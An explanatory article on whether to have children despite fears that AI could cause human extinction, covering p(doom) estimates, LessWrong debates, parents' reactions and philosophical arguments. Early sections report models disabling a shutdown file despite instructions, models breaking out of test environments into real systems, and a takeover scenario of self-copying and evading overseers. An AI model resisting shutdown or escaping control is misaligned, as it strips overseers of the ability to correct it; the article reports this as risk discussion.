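# Having Children Despite Fears That AI Will Cause Human Extinction

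## Who asks the question, and what they fear

Some people who want children wonder whether they should still have them, because they think artificial intelligence may kill everyone within years or decades. For a long time, this fear was mostly confined to a small circle of AI researchers, effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whom work on AI risk) and rationalists (the community around the internet forum LessWrong, which has discussed extinction by AI since the 2000s). In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from a leading AI company, millions of people outside that circle began to share the fear. Many of them were already parents, so they asked instead what to do about the children they had.

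### How AI might cause extinction

The fear is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task. AI companies are trying to build it next. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a guide for general readers, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that present systems cannot make humanity lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning alone over long periods, hiding what they do, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

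The argument starts from alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Nobody has solved it for superintelligence. If a very capable system had aims that differed from its makers', being switched off would hinder those aims, so a good enough planner would act to prevent it. Researchers have seen small versions of this. On *For Humanity*, The AI Risk Network's podcast about extinction risk, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research described giving models maths problems on a virtual computer, which then displayed a warning that it was about to shut down. The models found the file that controlled the shutdown and disabled it. When the researchers added a plain instruction to allow the shutdown, the models still disabled it in a meaningful share of runs.

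The next step is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, perhaps faster than people can check the results. If the resulting system had the wrong aims, it could copy itself, evade its overseers and attack with engineered diseases or by crippling infrastructure. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. In that case, "most people could die," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Even if AI systems obey people, someone could use a powerful one to make weapons of mass death.

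Ladish's result, in which a model edited a file to finish its maths, shows that the model will work around an instruction. The rest of the argument that AI could cause extinction depends on abilities that no system has yet shown. Systems came closer to those abilities in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without authorization, as PBS reported. Sceptics have long thought the whole argument implausible. An older editorial letter, The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, called extinction unlikely and expressed concern that talk of it was scaring young people away from the field.

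### p(doom) and timelines

People in the field summarise their views with two estimates. The first, p(doom), is the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control over society. The second, timelines, is how soon AI will match or far surpass human abilities. "Short" timelines here means within about ten years.

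These were the estimates in circulation in September 2026, along with one that Sherman, the host of *For Humanity*, gave that spring:

| Who | Estimate | Of what, and by when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | p(doom), no date | Axios |
| John Sherman, podcast host | 75–80% | p(doom), on a timeline of two to five years | The AI Risk Network |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome, no date | Axios |
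| Elon Musk | about 20% | p(doom), no date | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction, no date | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction within a decade | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer and founder of AMI Labs | no figure | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Axios |

These probabilities are personal judgments, not measurements. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate how often they kill their makers, and people who know the technology about equally well give estimates that differ by enormous factors. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making "a wild guess" and reporting a "gut feeling." Axios adds that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can express great uncertainty about something unprecedented, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's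 head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster. A couple who treat Hubinger's figure like an entry in a mortality table are giving it more precision than it has, but they would be just as mistaken to treat it as zero, since a guess can be too low.

For a prospective parent, the date matters as much as the probability. Sherman's timeline of two to five years dates from April 2026. A child conceived that month would be about four at the far end of it, and Sherman thinks doom is more likely than not. Hubinger's estimate leaves a chance of up to almost 90% that AI will not have wiped out humanity ten years from now. Both men are alarmed, but their estimates imply very different childhoods. Yampolskiy's figure is the highest of all but has no date, so a parent cannot tell from it alone at what age a child born now would die.

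### The question on LessWrong

On LessWrong, people who already took the risk seriously raised the question. In the post *Raising children on the eve of AI*, a parent asks, "Is it even ok to have kids?" and "Is it fair to the kids?" The writer does not think the question is new, and mentions a friend's parents who took a version of it to their priest in the 1980s. The writer is also unsure of the premise, because many groups in history have wrongly believed that the world was about to end, and does not want to be "a crackpot" who leaves the children unprepared for a fairly normal future.

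Meanwhile the underlying fear was becoming more respectable. In 2023 Amodei and many others signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for treating the risk as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a book for general readers. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* credits Soares with about half the work of making Yudkowsky's writing readable. By then public radio was running stories such as Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025).

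### *For Humanity* and its parents

Sherman made the most sustained attempt to bring the fear to ordinary families. A former journalist with a Peabody Award, he started his show *For Humanity* in late 2023 after reading about extinction risk and becoming frightened, according to the Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. He pitched the show at "regular people" and promised they would need no technical background. The first episodes explained the alignment problem and why nobody can see how an AI system reaches its answers. The next episodes were a two-part interview with Yampolskiy, which touched on how to talk to children about the risk, and one built from clips of a public debate.

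On 14 December 2023, Sherman turned from experts to mothers in "Moms Talk AI Extinction Risk", episode 7 of The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*. In his angry introduction, he wrote that "30-something tech dudes" think they have "our authorization to toy with killing our children." He said they have no such authorization, and that the children's own "yet unborn children" are also at risk.

Sherman accuses AI developers of gambling with other people's children without the parents' consent. The accusation has force even at a low p(doom), because a small risk that somebody else imposes for gain still needs a justification. Sherman doesn't suggest that the parents were wrong to have children, and mentions the unborn only as grandchildren whom extinction would take away. Someone deciding whether to conceive has nearly the opposite worry, that the child will exist and then lose everything early,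 so agreeing with Sherman may not help a couple decide.

The mothers' answers are only in the recording. Sherman doesn't name them or report their views in his written introduction, which ends by inviting people to watch. Other parents have appeared on the show since. In April 2025 he interviewed Dylan Pothier, a seventh-grader and prize-winning student author who worries about AI risk, together with Dylan's mother Bridget and a teacher. That November he and the poker champion Liv Boeree talked about "mama bear energy" in the AI safety movement. Dorothy Bartomeo, a mother of five, appeared in February 2026, but she talked about her attachment to a chatbot. Nobody discusses whether to have a child in the published summaries of the show's first two months, or in those from September 2025 to May 2026 on The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*. When parents and extinction come up together in these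 summaries, the discussion is about protecting children who already exist.

That may be partly strategic. When the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, hired Sherman, it planned new podcasts drawing on humour and "parental instinct", and he wanted extinction to become "a kitchen-table conversation". An appeal to protect your child works best on parents. Sherman now runs the AI Risk Network, a Baltimore non-profit. Idealist's *The AI Risk Network* gives its mission as communicating extinction risk to the general public.

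Sherman's show gained over 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months, but at a gathering of activists in Brussels in March 2026, he complained that almost nobody was turning up to act, even though he put public support at 80%. Later that month Philip Trippenbach, a communications strategist, told him that people searched the internet less for AI and extinction than for AI and jobs, or AI and children. Trippenbach suggested that "This isn't fair" might move people more than the prospect of everyone dying.

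### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In a post reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it rather than fake.

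Former employees had issued such warnings before, but this time Hubinger, a senior colleague who was staying, agreed in public. He replied, "Jacob is correct", and gave his estimate of over 10%. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger also said the danger from today's public models remains low, and *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path to How Artificial Intelligence Could Wipe Out Human Race* (2026) repeated this caveat to Megyn Kelly's audience. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Fortune (2026) reported, and politicians in Britain began to talk about treaties and bans.

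Two objections followed quickly. Some critics suspected marketing, since warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported Coxon's reply that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, which makes a financial motive hard to believe in his case. Critics including the journalist Taylor Lorenz also objected that he gave no specific instances of negligence, and a critical article in Fortune (2026) agreed. Giving up the equity doesn't answer this second objection, because it is good evidence that Coxon is sincere but only weak evidence about the size of the risk.

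*Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN report (Shammas, 2026), opens with Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three in Washington who had left the Brookings Institution, a research institute, to start an organisation on AI and jobs. She had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye at school and was a block away when she read the warnings on her phone and stopped abruptly. She knew the subject professionally, but "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said. Kinder has since proposed a movement along the lines of "Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk".

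Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia, hesitated before having her son, now three and a half, because of climate change and similar worries, according to *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of the CNN report. She had not thought about superintelligence then, but now she is rarely free of the fear of it, and she feels that a small group of people is holding everyone else hostage. Other mothers have turned to online forums for support as they ask themselves what it meant to bring a child into this world, and one from North Carolina travelled to Washington to urge her representatives to halt AI development. Kalaycı also cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI could seriously threaten humanity's existence, though people can believe this without changing their plans.

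Kinder, Black and the others in that account are already mothers, and they campaign or look back on their decision to have children. The LessWrong post frames the question so that someone without children could still act on the answer.

### Three questions in one

"Should we have children?" combines at least three questions, so people answering different ones can seem to disagree when they do not.

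Whether having a child is fair to that child depends on what the child's life would be like and how it might end, which p(doom) alone does not settle. The looser usage of "doom" includes both sudden death at eight along with everyone else and a long life in a ruined society. Exposing a child to the risk of one is very different from exposing them to the risk of the other.

Whether having a child would be good for the parents is a separate question from whether the child would be glad to have lived. Kinder described keeping her children alive as her "number one task" from the moment she became a mother. Someone who feels that way and has short timelines may face years of dread if they have a child, and may still badly want one.

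The effect on everyone else includes the hours that a new parent who works on AI safety would take from that work, how many children a society has if many people hesitate, and what friends or strangers conclude when someone who warns of extinction has a baby. A researcher might be confident that her child would have a good life, however short, and that she would love being a mother, but still put off having a child because of her work.

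## The cases for having children, for waiting and for having none

Two threads on LessWrong set out much of the argument. In December 2022 a member called Yoreth, who had always expected to have children, asked whether AI timelines had become too short for it, and whether Yoreth would be at fault, if AI killed everyone, for "having brought them into the world while knowing this would happen". A year later Martin Kunev asked, "Would you have a baby in 2024?", after reading a post in which Yudkowsky wondered whether anyone born after 2016 or 2020 would ever be employable at intellectual work. *Should you have children?*, a summary of 26 LessWrong posts on family planning, covers both threads. Most people who replied favoured having children, at least for someone who would have wanted them anyway. But they chose to reply, and several were already parents, so the threads are more useful for their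 arguments than as a poll.

### Planning for a future that may be normal

Many of the people who replied based their arguments on how little anyone knows about AI timelines. One pointed out that Yoreth may regret staying childless if no catastrophe comes. Another thought the fear resembled the fear of climate change that puts people off having children, and suspected that worried people in online communities were mostly frightening each other.

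Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gives general advice in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). He thinks that if somebody builds AI of human ability reasonably soon, it will very likely wipe out everything of value. He still tells readers to save, to avoid debts they hope never to repay, and to have children, because they "make the world and your own world better, even if the world then ends". A normal future could still happen, he argues, and people who haven't prepared for one start to feel the strain long before it arrives. He adds that living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for a month but feels hollow over the years.

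Most of Mowshowitz's advice concerns choices that people can undo. An American who has saved for retirement, for example, can withdraw the money early by paying a 10% penalty plus tax. But people can't undo a birth or, past a certain age, childlessness, so advice to stay flexible doesn't tell a couple which of the two to risk. His timelines were also "substantially longer and less confident" than Yudkowsky's. He thought his advice held even for people who expected doom within the decade, but that is still much less imminent than doom in two or three years.

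The summary of the LessWrong posts makes a different criticism of Mowshowitz's advice, that it is unclear whether he wants people to plan on their real probabilities or to act as if they believed in a normal future. If he means real probabilities, the answer ought to change to no at some combination of high p(doom) and bad prospects, but he doesn't say where. He writes that he would rather exist for a bit than never exist, but doesn't say how good that time would have to be.

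*Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* starts from what effective altruists learned about charity. Programmes that seemed well reasoned failed badly, and others worked in one place but not in the next. By that standard, a long argument about superintelligence, which nobody can test in advance, is a weak reason not to have a family. This objection is fair against forecasters who are nearly certain of doom, but weaker against those whose p(doom) is 10%, because they already allow for most of the reasoning being wrong.

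Outside these circles, AI is often one fear among several. In *Maybe Baby*, Craig Oliver (2026) describes a couple about his age who would be happy never to have grandchildren, citing war, pandemics, climate change, AI and the price of housing. He asked whether they really thought the future would be worse than the Black Death or the Second World War, and apparently they did. People raised children through both, so his comparison is a good answer to most of their list, but it is a poor answer to the fear of extinction, which would leave no survivors.

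In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise writes that she thinks a reasonably happy life is worth having even if AI cuts it short. She has changed little at home. Her children still go to school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier out of it. She tries to be "more grasshopper, less ant", which means more hugs, and more travel even when the children miss school for it. She keeps them away from chatbots for now and doesn't tell them much about extinction. Mowshowitz would not hide the risk from his children, but he thinks telling a child "you may not get to grow up" causes pointless distress.

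### The "freeroll"

One person told Kunev that having a child was basically a freeroll, a poker term for a bet that a player can win but can't lose. If people solve alignment, "having kids is great!" If they fail and AI quickly kills everyone, "it doesn't really matter if you have kids or not."

Taken literally, the freeroll argument makes p(doom) irrelevant. If a child adds something in the good futures and makes no difference in the bad ones, having the child is the better choice at a p(doom) of 10%, and also at Yampolskiy's 99.99%, as long as some good futures remain. This can't be right, for two reasons raised in the replies. Parents who expect the worst suffer more if they have a child to lose, and it might matter to the child that it is going to die. Either harm would make having a child a loss in the bad futures, so the choice would depend on p(doom) after all.

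The person who proposed the freeroll admitted that there are outcomes in between. A child might live through mass unemployment or a war that AI helped to start. There could also be outcomes worse than death, in which people survive but suffer so much that their lives are bad for them. A reader of Mowshowitz's advice worried that a child could "suffer unimaginably". People who answered Yoreth mostly assumed that AI would kill quickly, and the freeroll argument also depends on that assumption. Wise sets the worse outcomes aside, saying she hasn't thought them through, and tells anyone undecided to think about them more.

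### Alarmed people who had children anyway

One of the people who answered Yoreth had worked for about four years at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the most pessimistic forecasters. This person was having a child that year and cited it as an example of acting on one's stated views. The example shows that someone can have a high p(doom) and still want children after thinking hard about both.

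The same person described an exception. New parents "dip pretty hard into a place that's sustainable for a year or three", and the rewards come later. Someone who sees a substantial chance of disaster within two years might sensibly decide not to spend those years pregnant or looking after an infant.

A mother who answered Kunev had once reasoned in much the same way, assuming before her first child that a baby would not be worth having if the world ended within a few years. A month after the birth, she suddenly felt that "if the world ended tomorrow, it would have been worth it." By the time of the thread she was expecting her second. Her experience is evidence that the rewards can come early, though she warned that other people's might differ. Parents find it hard to admit, even to themselves, that they regret having a child, so prospective parents probably hear accounts like hers more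 often than accounts of regret. People who are content without children may be similarly biased in the other direction.

### Pronatalists and a shrinking population

Pronatalists hold that people should have more children, or that society should encourage them to. The pronatalist arguments in the LessWrong summary hardly address the fear of extinction. Jacob Falkovich argued in 2018 that having children is good for the children, their parents and the world, because the children will probably live better than their parents did and will make everyone richer by joining the economy. People with short timelines doubt this. One commenter replied to Falkovich that in an economy run by AI, humans "will have made themselves obsolete". The economist Robin Hanson's list of eight likely causes of falling fertility includes long career paths, city living and weaker religion, but not AI.

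Bryan Caplan's book *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids*, which a LessWrong member reviewed in 2012, argues that extra people benefit everybody else and that parents can relax because genes shape children more than parental effort does. Most of the benefit to others comes once the children are adults, so it shrinks if they may never reach adulthood. The claim about genes, if true, holds however long the world lasts, and it makes raising a child less work for a couple with little time. Some rationalists have also called children a long-term investment in AI research, but a baby born in 2027 won't be ready for that work until the late 2040s, which is too late for anyone who expects superintelligence by 2035.

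AI may remove the main public reason for pronatalism, which is that falling birth rates will leave too few workers. In September 2025 Luisa Rodriguez and Rob Wiblin, hosts of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, discussed the collapse in birth rates. Wiblin finds it interesting but doesn't worry about it. He expects AI to take over human work within decades, so a shortage of workers wouldn't have long to hurt the economy. He called this a fairly unusual view, and thinks a shrinking population is a real question for people who expect AI to disappoint. Human extinction would also make the worry pointless. Wiblin was already a father and Rodriguez was six months pregnant, and neither had needed the economic argument as a reason to have a child.

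A reader of Wise's essay made a different case for having children, arguing that humanity can't flourish alongside AI without a next generation and that people who think about the long term are well placed to raise it. The reader expected upheaval to unfold over decades, and the argument is weak if it happens within five years.

### Deciding against, and the dispute about the odds

A commenter on Mowshowitz's advice would love to have children but won't, "because I won't want them to die early". This reason doesn't depend on a theory about careers or the economy, and the argument that a normal future is possible weakens it only if the commenter thinks such a future is likely.

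In November 2025 a LessWrong writer described the same loss at greater length. The writer had hoped to raise a family in a world like the present one, but now thought AI would more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years. The writer still expected AI to improve life on average, because there was some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years, but did not expect to have children there either. Part of the appeal of parenthood was watching children discover the ordinary world, which might have to be simulated in a utopia. The writer thought simulated children without feelings would be no substitute, and that it would be wrong to put real children in a simulation worse than the world outside. Other readers asked why a simulation was needed, since children could simply grow up in the utopia. That part of the case does look weak, and it depends a good deal on the writer's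 own picture of family life.

The sharpest exchange was about the other part. One reader thought the writer had a better than 90% chance of raising a family in a fairly normal way, and pointed out that earlier generations had also raised children for a world unlike their own. When others pressed her, she gave very rough estimates of a 1% chance of superintelligence within 20 years and a 5% chance that it would kill everyone within a century of its creation. Together, these imply at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction by superintelligence in those 20 years, less than a thousandth of the writer's estimate, which was above one in two. A third person complained that she should have given her estimates at the start, because everything else she had written followed from them.

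The writer and the sceptical reader hardly argued about ethics. When another reader suggested that it could be fine to have a child who would die at ten or twenty, the sceptical reader agreed, but said this hadn't been her main point. She had meant that someone with a fairly high p(doom) below 50% could still expect to raise a family, and she hadn't realised that the writer's was higher. Part of their remaining disagreement was over the meaning of "having a family". The writer meant raising children to 18. For a parent who counts the first year as family life, the odds were much better, because the writer put the chance of doom within two years below 20%. The thread then returned to forecasting. One commenter multiplied four factors, 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, to get a risk of about 49% by 2035. Another objected that the factors couldn't simply be multiplied because the first two were correlated.

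An antinatalist, someone who thinks it wrong to bring new people into existence, objected to creating any life, and more strongly to creating one that the parent expects to end early. Nothing would answer the first objection, and only certainty that all will be well would answer the second.

People who think extinction is very unlikely or very likely can more or less decide on the probability alone. If the risk is one in 2,000 over 20 years, ordinary accidents are a greater danger to a couple. Many people's estimates fall in between. Two partners who both accept Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade can still disagree about having a baby, because only one of them can bear the risk.

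Some people try to make the risk bearable by comparing it with child mortality in the past. Before modern medicine, about half of all children died young, and people still had them. But diseases such as smallpox killed some children and not others, whereas extinction would kill all of them and their parents too. If four children each have an independent 50% chance of surviving, there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one survives. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one survives is only 50%, however many children the parents have.

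Some people find it hardest that they could do nothing to protect the child. A new parent who replied to Wise had not expected it to weigh so heavily to want a good world for a daughter and be unable to secure it. Another person, who had no children, foresaw this distress and preferred to wait for a safer world. Mowshowitz treats the same protective feeling as a benefit, since children give people "something to protect" and get them to step up. The feeling probably both distresses and motivates parents, and which effect is stronger may depend on whether they can do anything useful about AI.

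### Children and work on AI risk

For people whose work might reduce the risk, raising a child takes time from work that could help protect that child. One parent who answered Yoreth had stopped at one child for this reason. The parent's estimate of the chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2040 had risen from 30% to over 70%, and by the time of writing the parent expected it even sooner. The parent advised others to ask whether they were doing anything to reduce AI risk, and whether a child would seriously interfere with it.

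Anna Salamon and Oliver Habryka, two members of the rationalist community, discussed this conflict at an event in February 2021. According to the LessWrong summary, the case against having children was that they take time and attention, make it harder to give up an income or move abroad, and sometimes commit their parents to believing that the world will change slowly. Such a commitment would handicap someone whose job is to forecast AI. The case for having children was that they could increase people's motivation, and that having them was "less fake" than many other things people do, which might help with a subject as confusing as AI risk.

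Mowshowitz thinks having children takes less time away from work than it seems to, because nobody can do creative work all day. He would make exceptions for "a very small number of names", and tells the reader that "yours is not one of them." Wise doubts that parenthood makes people more productive, "especially for mothers". Rodriguez, for example, couldn't work as much as usual in the first three months of her pregnancy because of nausea. Losing that much working time matters far more to someone who thinks only three years remain than to someone planning for thirty. Later on, parents have more control over how much time they lose. Wiblin argues that children don't need the hours of play that modern parents feel obliged to spend with them, and Wise suggests spending a lot on childcare.

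Choosing not to have children can damage the work too. One effective altruist badly wanted children but decided against them so that she could put all her spare energy into doing good. She became so resentful that she came closer than ever to abandoning the effort. Later she babysat for three families and found that she didn't want children after all. Wise accepts both putting the work first and having a family even if the work suffers somewhat. But she thinks it would be corrosive if people in the field came to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication.

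### Waiting until the danger passes

One argument for waiting is that if superintelligence is close and goes well, a couple can have children afterwards, in a safer world. One person told Kunev that people who expect superintelligence fairly soon needn't worry much about age, because a friendly superintelligence would find ways to improve fertility later in life.

Suppose a woman of 32 waits five years. If AI kills everyone in that time, she will have spared herself and a child that loss, but also missed whatever years they would have had together. If AI goes well, she may have lost nothing, because new medicine could help her conceive later. If neither has happened by the time she is 37, she faces the same decision without that medicine and with a lower chance of conceiving, since fertility declines fairly steeply for many women through their thirties. Freezing eggs or embryos early reduces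 this risk but doesn't guarantee a child.

So waiting has the smallest downside for people who are confident that superintelligence will arrive soon, and only if its arrival settles whether the world is safe. Forecasters also push their dates back. In 2012 one transhumanist, a believer in using technology to go beyond human limits, urged people to hold off having children until humanity understood its new powers better. By the 2023 thread, when the same person put superintelligence zero to five years away, a woman who had taken that advice at 30 would have been 41.

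Other people in the threads didn't have five years to wait. One man's partner was older than him and they would not be ready for another three years, so he thought biological children had become unlikely and adoption more likely. Someone who answered Yoreth drew the opposite conclusion from short timelines and argued that a couple who are going to have children should hurry, because the early years are the hardest and older children will need less attention if AI starts to change everything at once.

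## Is a life that AI may cut short worth starting?

Couples who argue over whether to hurry or wait usually assume that having a child would be fair to the child. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Wise argues that it would be, because a reasonably happy life is better than none even if it is cut short. She guesses that most children are having a good time by about age one, so even another 5, 10 or 20 years would be well worth having.

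Wise's claim is about which lives are worth starting, meaning good enough to justify creating them. Whether a life is worth continuing is a different question. A happy six-year-old has friends, plans and a fear of dying, and almost everyone agrees that the child's life is worth continuing. Wise thinks it was also worth starting, even if everybody dies when the child is seven.

### What children can tell their parents

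When their parents asked, Wise's older children said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. A parent who replied to Kunev on LessWrong got the same answer from two children, aged nine and seven.

This evidence comes from one or two families, and the parents asked the questions. Wise also writes that her children don't really grasp anything worse than the pandemic, so they may have answered cheerfully without picturing what could happen. The main difficulty, which a larger sample would not remove, is that only people who exist can answer. If someone is never born, there is nobody to ask and nobody who could mind. A child's gladness shows a parent that the life feels good to the child, but not how it compares with never existing.

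Still, part of the dispute is how such a life would feel to the child. The antinatalist on LessWrong imagined a child learning that its parents had never expected it to drive a car or have a first kiss, and was sure the child would feel like the victim of a cruel joke. The children whose parents asked them didn't react that way. Another reader would rather have been born even if the parents had known their child would die at ten, and added that children who are angry about the state of the world are mostly not angry at their parents for having them.

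Some people wish they had never been born. One of them replied to Wise, claiming to speak for millions, and someone answered that billions feel otherwise. With so many people glad to exist, a given child is likely to be glad too, but that is no comfort to a child who isn't, and parents can't tell in advance which they will have.

Wise also relies on research in which happiness follows a U-shape over life, starting high in childhood. Her readers objected that in other analyses happiness simply falls with age, and that the later rise may appear only because unhappy people die sooner. Neither objection weakens her argument much, since the young are happiest either way. A more serious problem, which Wise herself raises, is that there is little good data on children's happiness, because it is hard to know what their answers mean.

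### When half of all children died

The comparison with past child mortality rests on a well-supported figure. In 2013, Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson combined records from hunter-gatherer groups and historical populations and estimated that about 27% of babies died in their first year and about 47.5% of children died before puberty. More than half of the children who died before puberty therefore died before their first birthday. A child killed by AI at ten would have lived much longer than most of them.

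The fact that people in the past had children anyway is weaker evidence than it looks. They had little reliable contraception, and they needed children to work and to look after them in old age. Probably few of them considered whether being born was fair to the child.

The antinatalist instead replied that those parents did not expect all their children to die early. They knew some might die of illness, but they assumed that their children would eventually have children. Parents who are nearly certain of doom can't assume that, but parents who accept Hubinger's figure of somewhat over 10% within a decade can. By their own estimate, their child is much more likely to grow up than a child was in most of history.

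What parents expect affects how much blame they deserve, but not how much the child loses. The antinatalist compared having a child now to creating one who is sure to die of cancer at ten. A reader answered that the child with cancer dies while its classmates grow up, whereas in an extinction they all die at about the same time. That would spare the child the misery of being left behind and the parents years of grief, but the child would still lose seventy years of life.

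### A worked example

The LessWrong writer who had given up hope of raising a family imagined a button with a 60% chance of killing whoever pressed it and a 15% chance of sending them to a utopia lasting billions of years. The writer would be very scared to press it, despite its enormous expected value. Purely as an illustration, suppose a newborn faces the same odds: a 60% chance that AI kills everyone when the child is ten, a 15% chance of utopia, cautiously counted as only 80 good years, and a 25% chance of a normal life of 80 good years.

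| What happens | Chance | Good years | Chance × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone when the child is 10 | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| Utopia, counted as a normal lifespan | 15% | 80 | 12 |
| A normal life | 25% | 80 | 20 |
| Expected total | | | 38 |

The expected 38 good years are less than half of the 80 the child could expect without the risk. But the child's alternative is never existing, which counts as zero here, and 38 is well above that. As in the freeroll argument, a higher p(doom) alone can't make the answer no, because even if AI were certain to kill the child at ten, the total would still be 10.

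Outcomes worse than death can make the total negative. LessWrong readers have imagined an AI that keeps people alive because it wants their attention, an AI that drugs them into contentment, and a human ruler who uses an obedient AI to punish enemies without end. If five percentage points of probability move from the normal life to an outcome like these, the normal life contributes 16 years instead of 20, and the good outcomes add up to 34. The total then stays positive unless the bad outcome is at least as bad as 680 good years are good, since 34 divided by 0.05 is 680. Over an 80-year life, every year would have to be 8.5 times as bad as a good year is good.

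Mass unemployment probably isn't bad enough to make a life not worth starting. Torture might be, and it could last far longer than 80 years, because technology that could keep people happy for billions of years could also keep them alive to suffer. One reader would refuse any chance of a thousand years of physical torture, even with a 99.99% chance of utopia. The example partly supports this view. A 5% chance of a thousand years of torture outweighs everything else in it, even if a year of torture is only as bad as a good year is good. If the chance is one in a thousand, a year of torture would have to be about 38 times as bad as a good year is good, which many people would believe.

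So much depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. One person who answered Yoreth saw no reason why an AI that wanted people gone would torture them first. Another reader argued that getting an AI to care about humans at all is so hard that anyone who managed it could probably make it care in a good way. A third replied that current language models arguably do care about humans in some way, and that living with one as dictator would still be frightening. These replies mostly concern an AI acting on its own aims, so they are less reassuring about a cruel person controlling an obedient AI.

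Cautiously counting a billion years of bliss as only 80 years also affects the result. It is hard to see why bliss should be capped this way if a thousand years of torture may count in full. But if both count in full, the answer depends on two tiny or unknown probabilities, each multiplied by a huge number, and the calculation is no longer much help to a couple deciding whether to have a baby.

### Whether good years count in favour of creating someone

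The example rests on the assumptions that good years can make up for bad ones, that never existing scores zero, and that a positive total counts in the child's favour. Many philosophers reject at least one of these.

Hardly anyone thinks a couple who don't want children owe it to a possible child to create it, even if it would be very happy. Philosophers often explain this by distinguishing "making people happy" from "making happy people". David Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), says most of them have thought we have moral reasons to make people happy but not to make happy people. On this view, the child's 38 expected years are no reason to have it, though the prospect of a miserable life would be a reason not to.

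Taken strictly, that would make the 5% chance of misery decisive, at least for the child's sake, because nothing could outweigh it. But every child who ever lived faced some chance of a miserable life, so the strict version rules out far more than births under the threat of AI. In a milder version, the good years in a life can offset the bad ones but don't provide a reason to create it. The reason then has to come from the parents' own wish for a child, and the short-life argument only answers the charge that they are being unfair, which is what Wise set out to do.

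Benatar goes much further and argues from an asymmetry between pain and pleasure that coming into existence is always a harm. Pain is bad and pleasure is good, but the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Not having a child avoids all the pain the child would have felt, which is an advantage. It also means the child's pleasures never happen, but nobody is deprived of them, so this is no disadvantage. Never existing is therefore better than even a very happy life, so long as that life would have contained some pain, and the 38 good years don't count in favor of starting it.

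He defends the asymmetry by arguing that it explains several common attitudes. People find it odd to have a child for the child's own sake, but not to avoid having one because it would suffer. Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had it, but they can't regret for a happy child's sake that they didn't. People also grieve for strangers who suffer far away, but not for the happy people who might have lived on uninhabited planets.

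David Boonin, one of the critics Benatar answers, described a Lucky Child who would have a million units of pleasure and a hundred of pain, and he thinks it is fine to conceive this child. In his view, missing out on a good life's pleasures does make non-existence worse, but couples who stay childless do nothing wrong because they haven't made things worse for any actual person. Benatar replies that the Lucky Child is not lucky enough, and that Boonin now has reason to regret that empty planets have no people. This is a fair objection, but a little regret about empty planets seems easier to accept than the belief that the Lucky Child's parents harmed it.

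Benatar's argument is also of limited help to someone worried specifically about AI, because it would have applied equally to a couple in 1960. Anyone who thought having children was acceptable before AI became frightening has already rejected some part of it.

Seana Shiffrin's 1999 argument is about consent. In her example, a rich man can't communicate with the people on a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off, so he flies over and drops blocks of gold on them. Most are delighted, but one block breaks a man's arm. He may end up glad of the gold and still have a serious complaint. Shiffrin thinks it can be right to injure people without their consent to save them from something worse, for example by breaking someone's arm while pulling them from a wreck, but much harder to justify injuring them just to give them a bonus. A child who is never born is in no danger, so in her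 terms life is a bonus, and it comes with pain, hard duties and death.

If Shiffrin is right, Wise can't justify having children by reporting that they are glad to be alive, any more than the rich man could justify his act by pointing to the gold. Shiffrin's objection becomes stronger as the risk rises, since parents who expect extinction are knowingly imposing an early death.

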